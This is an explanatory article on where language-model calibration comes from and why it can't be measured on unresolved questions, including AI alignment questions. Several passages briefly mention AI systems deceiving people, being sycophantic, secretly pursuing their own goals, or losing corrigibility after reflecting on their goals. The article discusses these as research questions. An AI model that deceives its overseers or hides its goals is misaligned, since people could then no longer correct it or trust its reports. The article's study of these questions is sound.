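# Where language-model calibration comes from, and whether it extends to questions the training text does not answer

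## Calibration and questions without an answer in the training text

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she announced a 30% chance. Meteorologists have long checked their forecasts this way, and machine-learning researchers now do the same for programs that attach a probability to each answer. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, assign probabilities to the next word and to whole answers, and can state one in plain text when a user asks how sure they are. On many questions with known answers, some of these probabilities are roughly calibrated, although nobody set out to train for that. It is much less clear how well calibrated they are on questions that no training document answers. Many questions in AI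 alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, are of this kind.

### Calibration, discrimination and scores

For a program that picks one answer and attaches a confidence to it, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

$$P(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

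Of a hundred answers with confidence 0.8, eighty should be right. Confidence varies continuously, so nobody can compute this exactly from a finite sample. Researchers instead sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and compare, within each bin, the average confidence with the share of right answers. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of those gaps, weighted by how many answers fall in each bin:

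$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $n$ is the total, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. An ECE of zero means that accuracy equals average confidence in every bin. Binned measures are somewhat sensitive to the choice of bins. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted one set of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with nine, ten and eleven equal bins and got three drastically different calibration plots.

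Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and it is a separate property from calibration. A made-up example shows how much the two can differ. Two forecasters look at the same ten answers, five of them right, and each gives every answer a probability of being right.

| Answer | Outcome | Cautious forecaster | Bold forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 50% | 99% |
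| 2 | right | 50% | 99% |
| 3 | right | 50% | 99% |
| 4 | right | 50% | 99% |
| 5 | wrong | 50% | 99% |
| 6 | right | 50% | 1% |
| 7 | wrong | 50% | 1% |
| 8 | wrong | 50% | 1% |
| 9 | wrong | 50% | 1% |
| 10 | wrong | 50% | 1% |
| **ECE** | | 0 | 0.19 |
| **Brier score** | | 0.25 | 0.196 |
| **Log loss** | | 0.693 | 0.929 |

The cautious forecaster is perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding which answers to believe. The statistician Philip Dawid gives a similar example in *On Individual Risk* (2014). He imagines a place where it rains every other day and a forecaster always announces 50%. That forecaster is calibrated, but so is a rival with a crystal ball who announces 100% for every rainy day and 0% for every dry one. The bold forecaster in the table does have information, since four of her five high-rated answers were right and only one of her five low-rated ones was. But her numbers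 are too extreme. She should have said 80% instead of 99%, and 20% instead of 1%.

The last two rows of the table combine both properties in one number. Write $x$ for the forecast and $y$ for the outcome, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is the average of $(x-y)^2$. Log loss is the average of $-\log x$ over right answers and $-\log(1-x)$ over wrong ones. Lower is better for both, and both are proper scoring rules (strictly proper, in fact), which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting her true probability. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If a fraction $q$ of some group of answers is right and she gives each of them probability $p$, her expected score is

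$$q(p-1)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

She has no control over the second term, so the best she can do is set $p = q$. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) carries the same algebra through for a whole set of forecasts. The Brier score comes out as reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. If a share $s_k$ of the forecasts has value $x_k$, the answers behind them are right with frequency $q_k$, and $b$ is the overall share of right answers, the three parts are

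$$R_{\text{reliability}} = \sum_k s_k (x_k - q_k)^2,$$

$$R_{\text{resolution}} = \sum_k s_k (q_k - b)^2,$$

$$U_{\text{uncertainty}} = b(1-b).$$

The reliability term penalizes miscalibration, the resolution term rewards discrimination, and the uncertainty term depends only on the questions. The cautious forecaster scores 0 − 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, and the bold one scores 0.0361 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.1961. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) considers a forecast useful when its resolution is larger than its reliability term, as the bold forecaster's is.

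Log loss ranks the two forecasters in the opposite order. Nearly all of the bold forecaster's penalty comes from answers 5 and 6, where she was almost certain and wrong. If she had said 80% and 20%, her Brier score would have been 0.16 and her log loss 0.50, both better than the cautious forecaster's. But nobody can tell her to make that correction before seeing the outcomes.

### Three readings of a model's confidence

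Developers build a language model in stages. In the first, they train a network on an enormous body of text, adjusting its parameters so that it assigns high probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word). The result is a base model, which continues text but follows instructions unreliably. The training objective at this stage is log loss on the next token, which is the main reason to expect base models to be calibrated.

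Post-training is any further training after pretraining. It uses demonstrations of good answers, people's preferences between answers, or answers that a program can grade, as in mathematics and coding. It produces the assistants and reasoning models that people use. Training a model to produce answers that people prefer or that earn high grades is different from training it to give accurate probabilities for the next token, so the model may lose whatever calibration it had before post-training.

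Token probability is the most direct measure of a model's confidence, because it is the network's own output. It works well when one token carries the whole answer, as with the letters A to D in a multiple-choice test. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) cites strong evidence that base models are typically calibrated at the token level. The method stops working when the same answer can be phrased in several ways. In the paper's example, a model asked for the capital of France may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, so the probability of the first token partly measures a choice of phrasing. One solution is to show the model its own answer and read off the probability it gives to the label "True". Both methods require access to token probabilities, which commercial services often withhold.

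Sampled confidence does not require that access. The experimenter asks the model the same question many times, groups the answers by meaning, and takes the share of the largest group. If seven answers out of ten amount to Paris, in whatever wording, the confidence is 70%. Calibration of this quantity is called semantic calibration. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, stress that sampled confidence measures agreement among the answers, and a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Picking the most frequent answer and reporting its frequency in the same samples also inflates the number. For a model split evenly between two answers, the share of the more frequent answer in a batch of ten will average about 62%. To correct for this, they choose the answer on one batch and measure its frequency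 on another.

Stated confidence is the number a model gives when asked how sure it is. In an ordinary chat, it is usually the only one of the three that the user sees. Because it is generated text, it need not match the other two. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, found that the openly available models they tested reuse a small set of numbers, most of them high. They also warn that a low ECE does not show that confidence is informative, whichever reading of confidence is used. If a model assigns 90% to every answer and is right 90% of the time, its ECE is zero, but its confidence is as uninformative as the cautious forecaster's.

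### Five kinds of question

Whether anyone can check these numbers depends on the question. It helps to sort questions by how their answers relate to the model's training text and to the training cutoff, the date when that text ends.

1. Some training document states the answer. What is the capital of France?
2. No document states the answer, but it follows from what the documents do contain. What is the product of these two nine-digit numbers?
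3. An event or an experiment settles the question after the training cutoff. Who will win next year's election?
4. Nobody has settled the question, though a recognised procedure could. Is every even number above two the sum of two primes, as Goldbach conjectured?
5. Nobody has settled the question, and there is no agreed procedure for doing so. Would an AI agent that accepts correction go on accepting it after reflecting on its goals?

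Few people outside the developer can search a model's training text, so an outsider often has to guess whether an answer was stated there or derived. Unanswered questions can also be answered later. If a mathematician proves Goldbach's conjecture, researchers can score the probabilities that today's models gave it as forecasts. Until a question is resolved, they have to use substitutes for a known answer. *UQ* (2025), a benchmark of unsolved questions, includes a prompt that has a language model judge proposed answers and reject any that is partial or merely reports that the problem is open. The judge's approval is some evidence that an answer is correct, but much weaker evidence than a proof.

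Alignment research has questions at both ends of the list's second half. The first is whether a given training method removes a given measured failure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents work on ten such failures, including deception and sycophancy (caving to a user's mistaken belief). An agent proposes a method and trains a small model with it for about half an hour. A separate program then measures how much of the gap between the untrained model's benchmark score and a perfect score the method has closed. There is also a benchmark the agents never see. If someone predicts before a run that the method will close at least half the gap on the hidden deception benchmark, the result will show whether they were right, as it would for a prediction about an election.

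Chen and his co-authors found that methods tuned on a single benchmark did not generalise, so they had the agents improve three to five benchmarks at once. An experiment like theirs can measure whether scores changed on particular tests, but no run of the program can settle whether the model has stopped deceiving people everywhere and for good.

The question about reflection is at the far end of the list. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes corrigible goals as ones that allow changes requested through designated channels, so that people can fix an AI system's errors or shut it down. Some alignment researchers expect an agent with such goals to want to keep them, and to repair small flaws in them as it gets more capable. Others think that an agent which rethinks the concepts its goals rest on could end up with almost any goals, even if it wants to stay the same. It is hard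 to say what observation would decide between these views. Hudson tested his proposal in gridworlds (simple simulated environments) and on language models through their prompts, and the models behaved corrigibly, but these results are weak evidence about an agent that has spent a long time revising its own ideas.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, that nobody can safely put a very capable system where it could do serious harm to see whether it does. Researchers can run a safer version of this test, such as having a current model reason about its values at length and then checking whether it still accepts shutdown. This would be a good experiment with a scorable result, but how much it reveals about the very capable system is a matter of judgement, and experts who disagree about how that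 system would behave would probably disagree about this too.

### Why unsettled questions leave calibration unmeasured

Every measure above needs both a confidence and an outcome. ECE, for example, compares confidence with the share of answers that were right, so it can't be computed without outcomes. Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, point out that even one outcome isn't enough, because a single success after a 70% forecast is compatible with either good or terrible calibration. One can only assess calibration over a collection of forecasts. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020) contains the stronger result that when inputs effectively never repeat, no test on a finite dataset can verify that a deterministic forecaster is calibrated case by case.

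A claim that a model is calibrated is a claim about that model on a particular set of scored questions, and the choice of set can hide miscalibration. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to each of 1,000 answers and 800 are right, so it looks perfectly calibrated. If 900 of the questions were factual and it got 747 of them right, then it got only 53 of the other 100, which were research questions. It was overconfident by 27 points on the research questions, which the pooled figure does not show. Anyone with the outcomes can find the problem by scoring the two groups separately. But if the research questions were unsolved, they could not be scored, and the model's published record would cover only the factual questions.

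The remaining option is to infer from questions that do have outcomes. This is a reasonable inference, and people often make it about human experts. Dawid asks why anyone should care about his personal probability that a prisoner up for parole will turn violent. He answers that others can test many of his forecasts together and, if they hold up, place "some limited confidence" in the one about this prisoner, provided there is enough relevant data to run the tests. For parole there are plenty of earlier prisoners, though people can argue over which of them are similar enough to count. For Goldbach's conjecture, the closest cases are other conjectures that mathematicians have since settled, and those may well have been easier. For an agent reflecting on its goals, it isn't obvious what the earlier cases would be.

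A researcher planning six months of alignment work might ask a model whether a training method will cut sycophancy on a named benchmark, and whether the resulting disposition would survive reflection. The model may well answer "80%" to both. For the benchmark question, she could collect fifty of the model's past forecasts and see how often the 80% ones came true. She has no such record for the other question. She could judge the model's argument herself, but Bowkis and co-authors argue that human judgement on questions of this type is systematically flawed, and that training on human approval concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Asking several copies of the model is also a weak check, because they share the same weights and training data, so their errors will tend to coincide.

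Bowkis and co-authors examine plans in which AI agents take over more and more alignment research. Each round of work ends with an estimate of the probability that the next system is not secretly pursuing a goal of its own. People would decide whether to deploy the system based partly on that estimate. If it is too high, they may find out only after deployment.

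## Why next-token training produces calibration

Whether to rely on a language model's probability estimates depends partly on why language models are calibrated. The usual explanation is that miscalibrated probabilities make text predictions slightly worse, so training on prediction corrects them. This is probably right for short answers to ordinary questions, but it depends on an assumption about which improvements training finds. For real networks, that assumption is still a conjecture.

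### A model that matched the text exactly

Let $x$ be a piece of text, such as a question, and let $p(y \mid x)$ be how often the continuation $y$ follows it in the kind of text developers train on. The model has its own probability, $q(y \mid x)$. Its expected log loss, also known as cross-entropy, splits into two parts:

$$H(p,q) = -\sum_y p(y \mid x)\log q(y \mid x) = H(p) + D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q).$$

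$H(p)$, the entropy of the text, measures how unpredictable the continuation is, and no model can reduce it. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when $q$ equals $p$ and positive otherwise. So the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies. Log loss is therefore a proper scoring rule, applied here to many possible continuations instead of a yes-or-no outcome.

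The same holds for whole answers. The probability of a sequence is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it, so

$$-\log q(y \mid x) = -\sum_i \log q(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}),$$

and the next-token losses add up to the loss on the entire answer. Suppose 60% of the texts that pose some question go on to answer "Paris", in whatever wording. A model at the minimum would write a Paris answer 60% of the time. It would be calibrated for tokens, for sentences and for meanings, as a predictor of what people write.

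No real model reaches that minimum, because networks have limited size and training finds an approximate local minimum at best. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model that falls short of the minimum can be badly calibrated even when the loss is a proper one. Its example uses logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped probability curve to data. Half the cases are negative, with $x$ spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half are positive, with $x$ spread evenly between −1 and 3. The two classes are therefore equally common between −1 and 1, and outside that range $x$ determines the class. The S-curve with the lowest log loss gives a case at $x = 0.9$ a probability of about 0.79 of being positive, when the true figure is 0.5. A predictor that ignored $x$ and always answered 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated, but its loss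 is higher, so minimising the loss favours the miscalibrated curve. The user guide of scikit-learn, a popular software library, claimed that logistic regression is well calibrated by default because it optimises log loss directly, which is not true in general.

### Improvements that cost nothing to find

Błasiok and colleagues replace the global minimum with a much weaker condition. They prove that, for any strictly proper loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no post-processing rule lowers its expected loss. A post-processing rule changes a finished model's outputs by looking only at those outputs, such as "whenever the model gives 0.7, give 0.6 instead".

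If the predictor is calibrated, a fraction $v$ of the cases where it outputs $v$ turn out positive. For a proper loss, $v$ is then the best single number for that group, so no rule for adjusting its outputs can lower the loss. If the predictor isn't calibrated, the fraction of positives differs from the output for some outputs, and replacing those outputs with the true fractions lowers the loss.

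Say a model gives probability 0.7 to a group of answers of which 60% are right. Its expected loss, in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), is

$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 \approx 0.696.$$

If it gave 0.6 instead, the loss would be

$$-0.6\ln 0.6 - 0.4\ln 0.4 \approx 0.673.$$

The model could reduce its loss by those 0.023 nats just by lowering one number, without learning anything about which answers are wrong. This is also why a model can meet the condition while its loss is far above the minimum. Dawid's forecaster who announces 50% every day cannot lower the loss any further with this kind of adjustment, although a forecaster who knew the outcomes in advance would score far better.

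A large miscalibration can correspond to a small saving. Błasiok and colleagues measure miscalibration by smooth calibration error (smCE), which is the largest average product of the model's errors with any gently varying function of its outputs. It avoids the jumps that binning causes in ECE. They compare it with the post-processing gap, the most that a gently varying rule can take off the loss. For squared loss,

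$$\text{smCE}^2 \le \text{gap} \le 2\,\text{smCE}.$$

A model that always predicts 0.7 when the true probability is 0.6 has a smooth calibration error of 0.1 and a gap of 0.01, the smallest the inequality allows. A similar result holds for log loss, where the gap is at least twice the square of the calibration error. If training has left a gap of no more than 0.005 nats, the calibration error is therefore at most 0.05. But predicting 0.61 when the true probability is 0.60 raises the log loss by only about 0.0002 nats. So even if the whole argument is right, we should expect only approximate calibration, because the last few percentage points of error hardly affect the loss.

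Two things could explain why, after training, no simple rule applied to the outputs would lower the loss much. First, such a rule amounts to a few extra layers on top of the network, and a developer who could noticeably lower the loss by adding a few layers would presumably have done so. Second, a deep network may need only a small change to its parameters to apply the rule, so gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters a little at a time, would have made that change by the end of training if it helped. Błasiok and colleagues call this conjecture informal and speculative.

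One theorem covers a more idealised kind of training, which minimises the squared loss plus a penalty of $\lambda$ times the model's complexity. If adding a rule raises complexity by at most one unit, then no rule can reduce the squared loss by more than $\lambda$ at the minimum, since otherwise adding it would have lowered the total. The smooth calibration error is therefore at most $\sqrt{\lambda}$. Some theorists suspect that gradient descent on neural networks behaves like training with such a penalty, but nobody has found the penalty's exact form. The theorem does explain why logistic regression fails at calibration, since most of the useful rules would turn its S-curve into a shape it cannot represent.

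There is an even simpler version of the argument in Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Let $A$ be the set of all texts to which the model gives more than some threshold probability. Multiply the probability of every text in $A$ by a factor $s$ and rescale so that the total is one. Apart from a constant, the loss becomes

$$-p(A)\log s + \log\bigl(1 + (s-1)\,q(A)\bigr),$$

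and its slope at $s = 1$ is $q(A) - p(A)$. Unless the slope is zero, nudging $s$ up or down lowers the loss. So if training has already made every helpful nudge, the total probability the model gives to $A$ equals the frequency of $A$ in real text. This is a much weaker property than a low ECE, since it compares only two totals. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that knows nothing about the language and spreads its probability evenly over all texts has it too.

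### Image classifiers and the loss on new data

The savings above are on new data, whereas training lowers the loss on the training examples. If the two losses differ enough, a model can have no savings left on its training set and still be badly miscalibrated on new data. Something like this seems to have happened with image classifiers. The small networks of the early 2000s were well calibrated, the larger ones that Guo and colleagues tested in 2017 were overconfident, and many later ones are well calibrated again.

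Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference between these classifiers and language models to how people train them. Practitioners judge an image classifier by its error rate on test images, and often keep training after the loss on those images has started to rise. A hypothetical example shows how the rise can go unnoticed. A network that chooses between two labels correctly labels all of its training images and 95% of the test images.

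| Probability given to the chosen label | Training loss | Test accuracy | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 95% | 0.199 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 95% | 0.346 |

More training moves the network from the upper row to the lower one, where it assigns 99.9% probability to labels that are right 95% of the time. Someone watching only the training loss and accuracy columns would see no reason to stop, because loss falls and accuracy doesn't change.

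Developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises. They also have so much text that, as Błasiok and colleagues note, many models go through it only once. Each batch is then new to the model, so lowering the training loss is practically the same as lowering the loss on unseen text. This account fits the known cases, although its proponents already knew those cases when they proposed it. It also implies that base models aren't calibrated by nature, and that one trained many times over on a small corpus should be overconfident, as the 2017 classifiers were.

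### From tokens to meanings

So far the output has been a single probability, but when a model answers an open question, the probability of an answer is spread over its many wordings. A model could be right on average about each next token and still give the wrong total probability to the sentences that mean "Paris".

Nakkiran and colleagues, whose paper appeared in November 2025 and then at the ICLR conference in 2026, try to explain why base models get these totals roughly right. They begin with a function $B$ that takes a question and an answer and returns a class, such as "Paris" or "Rome". The model's probability for class $k$ is the sum over all answer strings $z$ in that class:

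$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z:\,B_x(z)=k} q(z \mid x).$$

If the model gives 0.40 to "Paris", 0.20 to "It's Paris" and 0.10 to "The capital of France is Paris", the class has probability 0.7. Sampled confidence estimates the largest class probability. The mathematics does not require $B$ to group answers by meaning. It could group them by number of letters, and a model may well be calibrated for one grouping and miscalibrated for another.

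A language model assigns probabilities to strings and never outputs $\pi_x(k)$ itself, so the rule "give 0.6 instead of 0.7" has to be applied by adjusting string probabilities. The adjustment multiplies the probability of every string in the top class by one common factor, then rescales all the probabilities so they sum to 1. Lowering 0.7 to 0.6 takes a factor of about 0.643. After rescaling, every Paris sentence has six sevenths of its old probability and every other sentence has four thirds. In the paper, the factor is $e^{\tau(v)}$, where $v$ is the model's confidence in its top class and $\tau$ is any function with values between −1 and 1. The family of all these adjustments is called $\mathcal{W}_B$, and a model is locally loss-optimal against it if no member of the family lowers the loss.

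Theorem 7 states that a model is perfectly calibrated for its top class if and only if it is locally loss-optimal against $\mathcal{W}_B$. To see why, apply a small fraction of an adjustment $\tau$ and look at how the loss begins to change. The slope is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\tau(v)\,\bigl(v - \mathbb{1}\{\text{the reference answer is in the top class}\}\bigr)\bigr].$$

For every $\tau$ the family also contains $-\tau$, so if the slope were nonzero, one of the two would lower the loss. The slope can be zero for every $\tau$ only if, among questions with confidence $v$, the reference answer falls in the top class a fraction $v$ of the time, which is the definition of calibration. Conversely, if the model is calibrated, no adjustment in the family lowers the loss, because the loss is convex in these adjustments and a point of zero slope is therefore a minimum. In the Paris example, if the reference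 answers to such questions are in the top class only 60% of the time, the adjustment lowers the loss by 0.023 nats per answer. This is the same reduction as in the single-number case, because the probabilities of all the wordings of "Paris" change by the same ratio.

The paper fully proves Theorem 7 and an approximate version for models that are nearly calibrated. But the theorem applies to any model, including one with random parameters, which would fail both conditions. To conclude that trained language models are calibrated, we also need to know that they are locally loss-optimal against $\mathcal{W}_B$, which the paper conjectures but does not prove.

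The main assumption in Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation, which they label informal, is that pretraining has already made any helpful adjustment that is easy for the model to learn. "Easy" means that a small add-on to the network, of the kind developers use to fine-tune models with little compute, could learn to reproduce the adjusted model. As partial support, they cite a 2024 theorem by Błasiok and others, who proved roughly that minimising the loss over a family of somewhat larger networks yields a model that is locally optimal against adjustments small networks can represent. Real training doesn't reach that minimum, so the theorem is only suggestive.

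The assumption is plausible because it is much weaker than assuming that training reaches a global minimum. But if one token in a thousand decides an answer like the Paris one, correcting the confidence lowers the average loss per token by only about 0.00002 nats, and it isn't obvious that training achieves reductions that small. On the other hand, a single correction would apply to many questions at once, and the training signal from all of them would push in the same direction. Only measurements can settle how much of this reduction training achieves.

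### Adjusting an answer one token at a time

Even if training makes every easy adjustment, are the ones in $\mathcal{W}_B$ easy? A language model writes one token at a time. To make a Paris answer less likely it has to change its probabilities before there is any sentence to classify. Theorem 10 shows what the change would have to be. The adjusted probability of the next token $z_i$ is proportional to

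$$q(z_i \mid x, z_{<i}) \cdot \bigl[\,1 + (e^{\tau(v)} - 1)\,g_i\,\bigr],$$

where $g_i$ is the probability that the answer will end up in the top class, given everything written so far and the candidate token $z_i$. In the running example $e^{\tau(v)} - 1$ is about −0.357. For the first token of the answer, this gives:

| Candidate first token | Chance of ending in the Paris class | Factor in brackets | Change after rescaling |
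|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 1 | 0.643 | × 0.857 |
| "Rome" | 0 | 1 | × 1.333 |
| "The" | 0.7 | 0.75 | × 1 |

A sentence that starts with "The" may still name either city, with the same odds as before, so the probability of "The" does not change. The correction comes later, at the token that names the city.

Once the model has $v$ and $g_i$, the adjustment takes very little computation. Theorem 10 proves that it is then easy to represent, because a small circuit on top of the original network can carry it out. It is a further conjecture that gradient descent can also learn it easily. The hard part is computing $v$ and $g_i$, which are facts about the model's own future output. To compute them, the model does not need to know the capital of France, only how likely it is to answer "Paris".

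Nakkiran and colleagues predict that a base model will be calibrated on the meaning of its answers if it can predict, from the question alone, how its answers will be distributed over the classes. This should be possible for a short factual question, but it often isn't for a long calculation, because the final answer depends on working that the model has yet to write. The theory also gives no reason to expect calibration from a model later trained for reward, since Theorem 7 requires a proper loss such as cross-entropy. Their experiments mostly agree with these predictions.

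An experimenter can test the condition without knowing any right answers, which makes the theory unusually easy to test on questions nobody has answered. She samples the model's answers to a set of questions, trains a small add-on to predict the classes of those answers from the questions alone, and measures how far its predictions fall short of the best possible. To conclude that a model that passes is calibrated, she also needs the assumption about training, and the questions must resemble the training text.

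The argument covers only the model's most probable answer. Suppose a model gives 70% to Paris, 20% to Rome and 10% to Berlin. Showing that the whole list is calibrated would require local optimality against adjustments that depend on all three numbers together. With many possible answers, the family of such adjustments is too large to learn from any realistic sample, as the paper points out. So the theory gives some reason to trust the 70%, but much less to trust the 20% or the 10%, which is a problem for anyone who wants a model's probability of an unlikely disaster.

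### Drift in long texts

Research on long generations shows that training does miss some available reductions in log loss. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compare a model's log loss $L$, the average of $-\log q$ over text people wrote, with its entropy $H(q)$, the same average over text the model wrote. They call a model entropy calibrated if the two are equal. Generated text tends to become incoherent when the entropy is too high and repetitive when it is too low.

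The same slope argument applies here. Raising the probability of every complete text to the power $1 + \alpha$ and rescaling makes likely texts likelier when $\alpha$ is positive. The slope of the loss at $\alpha = 0$ is $L - H(q)$, where $L$ is the model's log loss and $H(q)$ is its entropy. If the entropy is higher than the log loss, a little sharpening would lower the loss. A model whose loss cannot be lowered by any small change in $\alpha$ would therefore be entropy calibrated.

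Real base models are not calibrated over long stretches of their own text. Cao and colleagues tested four families of models, with up to about 70 billion parameters. They gave each model the first 128 tokens of a Wikipedia passage, a short story or a solution to a programming problem (with the writing prompt or problem statement where there was one), and had it continue for up to 1,024 tokens. The loss per token on human text stayed steady or fell slightly as the text went on, but the entropy per token on the models' own text kept rising.

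They think the cause is that errors accumulate. In training a model continues human text, but in use it continues its own, and one odd token makes the next one harder to predict. They illustrate this with a toy model that loses coherence whenever it produces a token it saw only once in training. If token frequencies follow a power law with exponent $a$, the chance of producing such a token shrinks with the amount of training data $m$ as $m^{1/a - 1}$. For ordinary prose $a$ is close to 1, so more data barely helps, whereas for the programming solutions it was about 1.5. The measurements roughly agreed. Miscalibration fell with model size to the power −0.3 or so on code, but only about −0.05 on prose. They calculate that at an exponent of −0.10, cutting miscalibration tenfold would take ten billion times as much data. They acknowledge that three datasets are too few to establish the link between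 word frequencies and scaling, but entropy rose in all the model families they tested.

Low loss doesn't rule out this drift mathematically either. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) restates a bound from 2020 on how far entropy and loss can differ. Even if the model's average KL divergence from real text is only 0.001 nats per token, the bound permits any entropy for texts of a thousand tokens.

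Training leaves this saving unused because sharpening the distribution over complete texts requires rescaling over every text the model could write, which nobody can compute. Doing it token by token would require forecasting, for each candidate token, the entropy of everything that might follow. Like $g_i$ above, this is a fact about the model's own future output, but for a thousand tokens of prose it is presumably much harder to compute than the chance of saying "Paris". So the result doesn't refute Nakkiran and colleagues' account, which promises only the easy improvements, but it shows that the account's scope depends heavily on which improvements count as easy. In practice, entropy starts out close to the loss and drifts away gradually, so the drift is small in a one-sentence answer but becomes significant over a ten-page argument about whether a training method is safe.

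The common ways of reducing entropy also raise the log loss on human text. Lowering the temperature, which sharpens each next-token distribution separately, has this effect. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning (post-training a model to follow instructions) does too, and that it left the entropy of some of the largest models too low. They prove that the trade-off is avoidable in principle. Given accurate predictors of future entropy, a procedure that reweights each candidate token can bring entropy close to the loss without raising the loss. It needs a separate predictor for every position and every candidate token, so they don't propose using it in practice. Ahmed and Singh's variant requires less computation because it looks a limited number of tokens ahead and computes the entropy for only a handful of candidates. They report more varied stories, more faithful summaries and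 better results in mathematical reasoning than with the usual sampling methods.

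## What the theory implies when no document gives the answer

The explanation so far concerns how well a model predicts text. For a question like "What is the capital of France?", predicting text is much the same as knowing the truth, because nearly everyone who writes an answer writes the right one. On an open question, writers disagree, and nobody yet knows which of them are right.

### What writers assert and what is true

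Suppose 100 documents in the training text take a position on some open claim. In 70 of them the author asserts it, and in the other 30 the author denies it. If a model gives the assertion probability $q$, its average loss on these passages is

$$-0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $q = 0.7$, where it comes to 0.61 nats. Whether the claim is true makes no difference to this formula. If it is true and a model somehow gave it 0.99, the loss would be 1.39 nats, more than twice as high, because the model would have given only 1% to each of the 30 denials. Training would push it back towards 0.7.

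A model can also give a claim different probabilities in different contexts. Suppose 60 of the assertions and 5 of the denials are in blog posts, and the other 10 assertions and 25 denials are in journal articles. The model with the lowest loss then gives the claim a probability of 92% in a blog post and 29% in a journal article, and both are calibrated as predictions of what people write. Any question put to the model has some context, and the choice of context can change the answer by more than 60 percentage points.

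Theorem 7, the equivalence between calibration and local loss optimality, compares a model's confidence with a reference answer that comes from the same source as the text the model predicts. For trivia, the answer that documents usually state is also the true one, so good calibration on trivia does not show whether the model is calibrated to what documents state or to what is true.

Nakkiran and colleagues exempt TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, in their Remark 17. They expect models to behave differently on it because it doesn't resemble the training text in the way their theory requires, so miscalibration there would not count against the theory. The exemption is reasonable, since many documents repeat misconceptions that the test counts as wrong. But it also makes the theory harder to refute. Unless someone decides beforehand which datasets are similar enough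 to the training text, a defender could dismiss any bad result by saying that the dataset wasn't similar enough.

Kalai and colleagues also list errors in the training text ("garbage in, garbage out") among the causes of false output. Someone who knows the right answer can catch a model repeating a known misconception, but nobody can yet tell whether the majority view on an open question is mistaken.

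### How much of the training text a question resembles

The exemption comes from a more general limit of the theory, which predicts calibration only on the distribution a model trained on. No developer pretrains a model on trivia questions alone, so Nakkiran and colleagues assume in footnote 4 that the result also holds for each test set separately. They consider this plausible if the test set is a reasonably sized part of the pretraining distribution.

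Suppose resolved questions about AI alignment make up one in 100,000 of the answered questions in the training text, and the model gives 70% on them when it should give 60%. Correcting that error would reduce the average loss per answered question by only 0.00000023 nats. If the same correction also helped on other subjects, the model could easily learn it. If alignment questions needed a separate correction, training would do very little to produce it, and the model would probably be as overconfident or underconfident on them as it had learned to be on other subjects.

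Nakkiran and colleagues sketch a more careful treatment of this problem using multicalibration, which means calibration within each of several groups of questions. A model is calibrated separately on trivia and on school mathematics if no adjustment lowers its loss, including adjustments that depend on which group a question belongs to. By their usual heuristic, a model should reach this state if it can predict its own answers and tell the groups apart. They think the models they tested could tell the groups apart, because the datasets are easy to distinguish.

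A model can probably recognise open research questions too, since authors often say that a problem is open. But recognising such questions as a group is only useful if the training text contains answers to them. If nobody has answered a question, the text has no reference answer, so changing the model's confidence in the true answer cannot change the loss.

The format of a question can also mislead a model. Test sets usually put a few solved examples before each question, so the most natural continuation is another definite answer. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) gives the example of a prompt that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named". No true completion exists, but a model is unlikely to stop and say that it doesn't know, because such admissions are rare in documents. An open question in a quiz format may also draw a definite answer, even from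 a model that would call the problem open in an ordinary paragraph.

### Answers a model can predict in advance

The theory's other condition, that a model can predict its own answers from the question alone, usually fails when the answer takes long reasoning. If a model needs ten pages to work out whether an agent's goals would survive reflection, it usually can't predict its conclusion before it starts. The model might still be calibrated for some other reason, but this theory gives no grounds to expect calibration.

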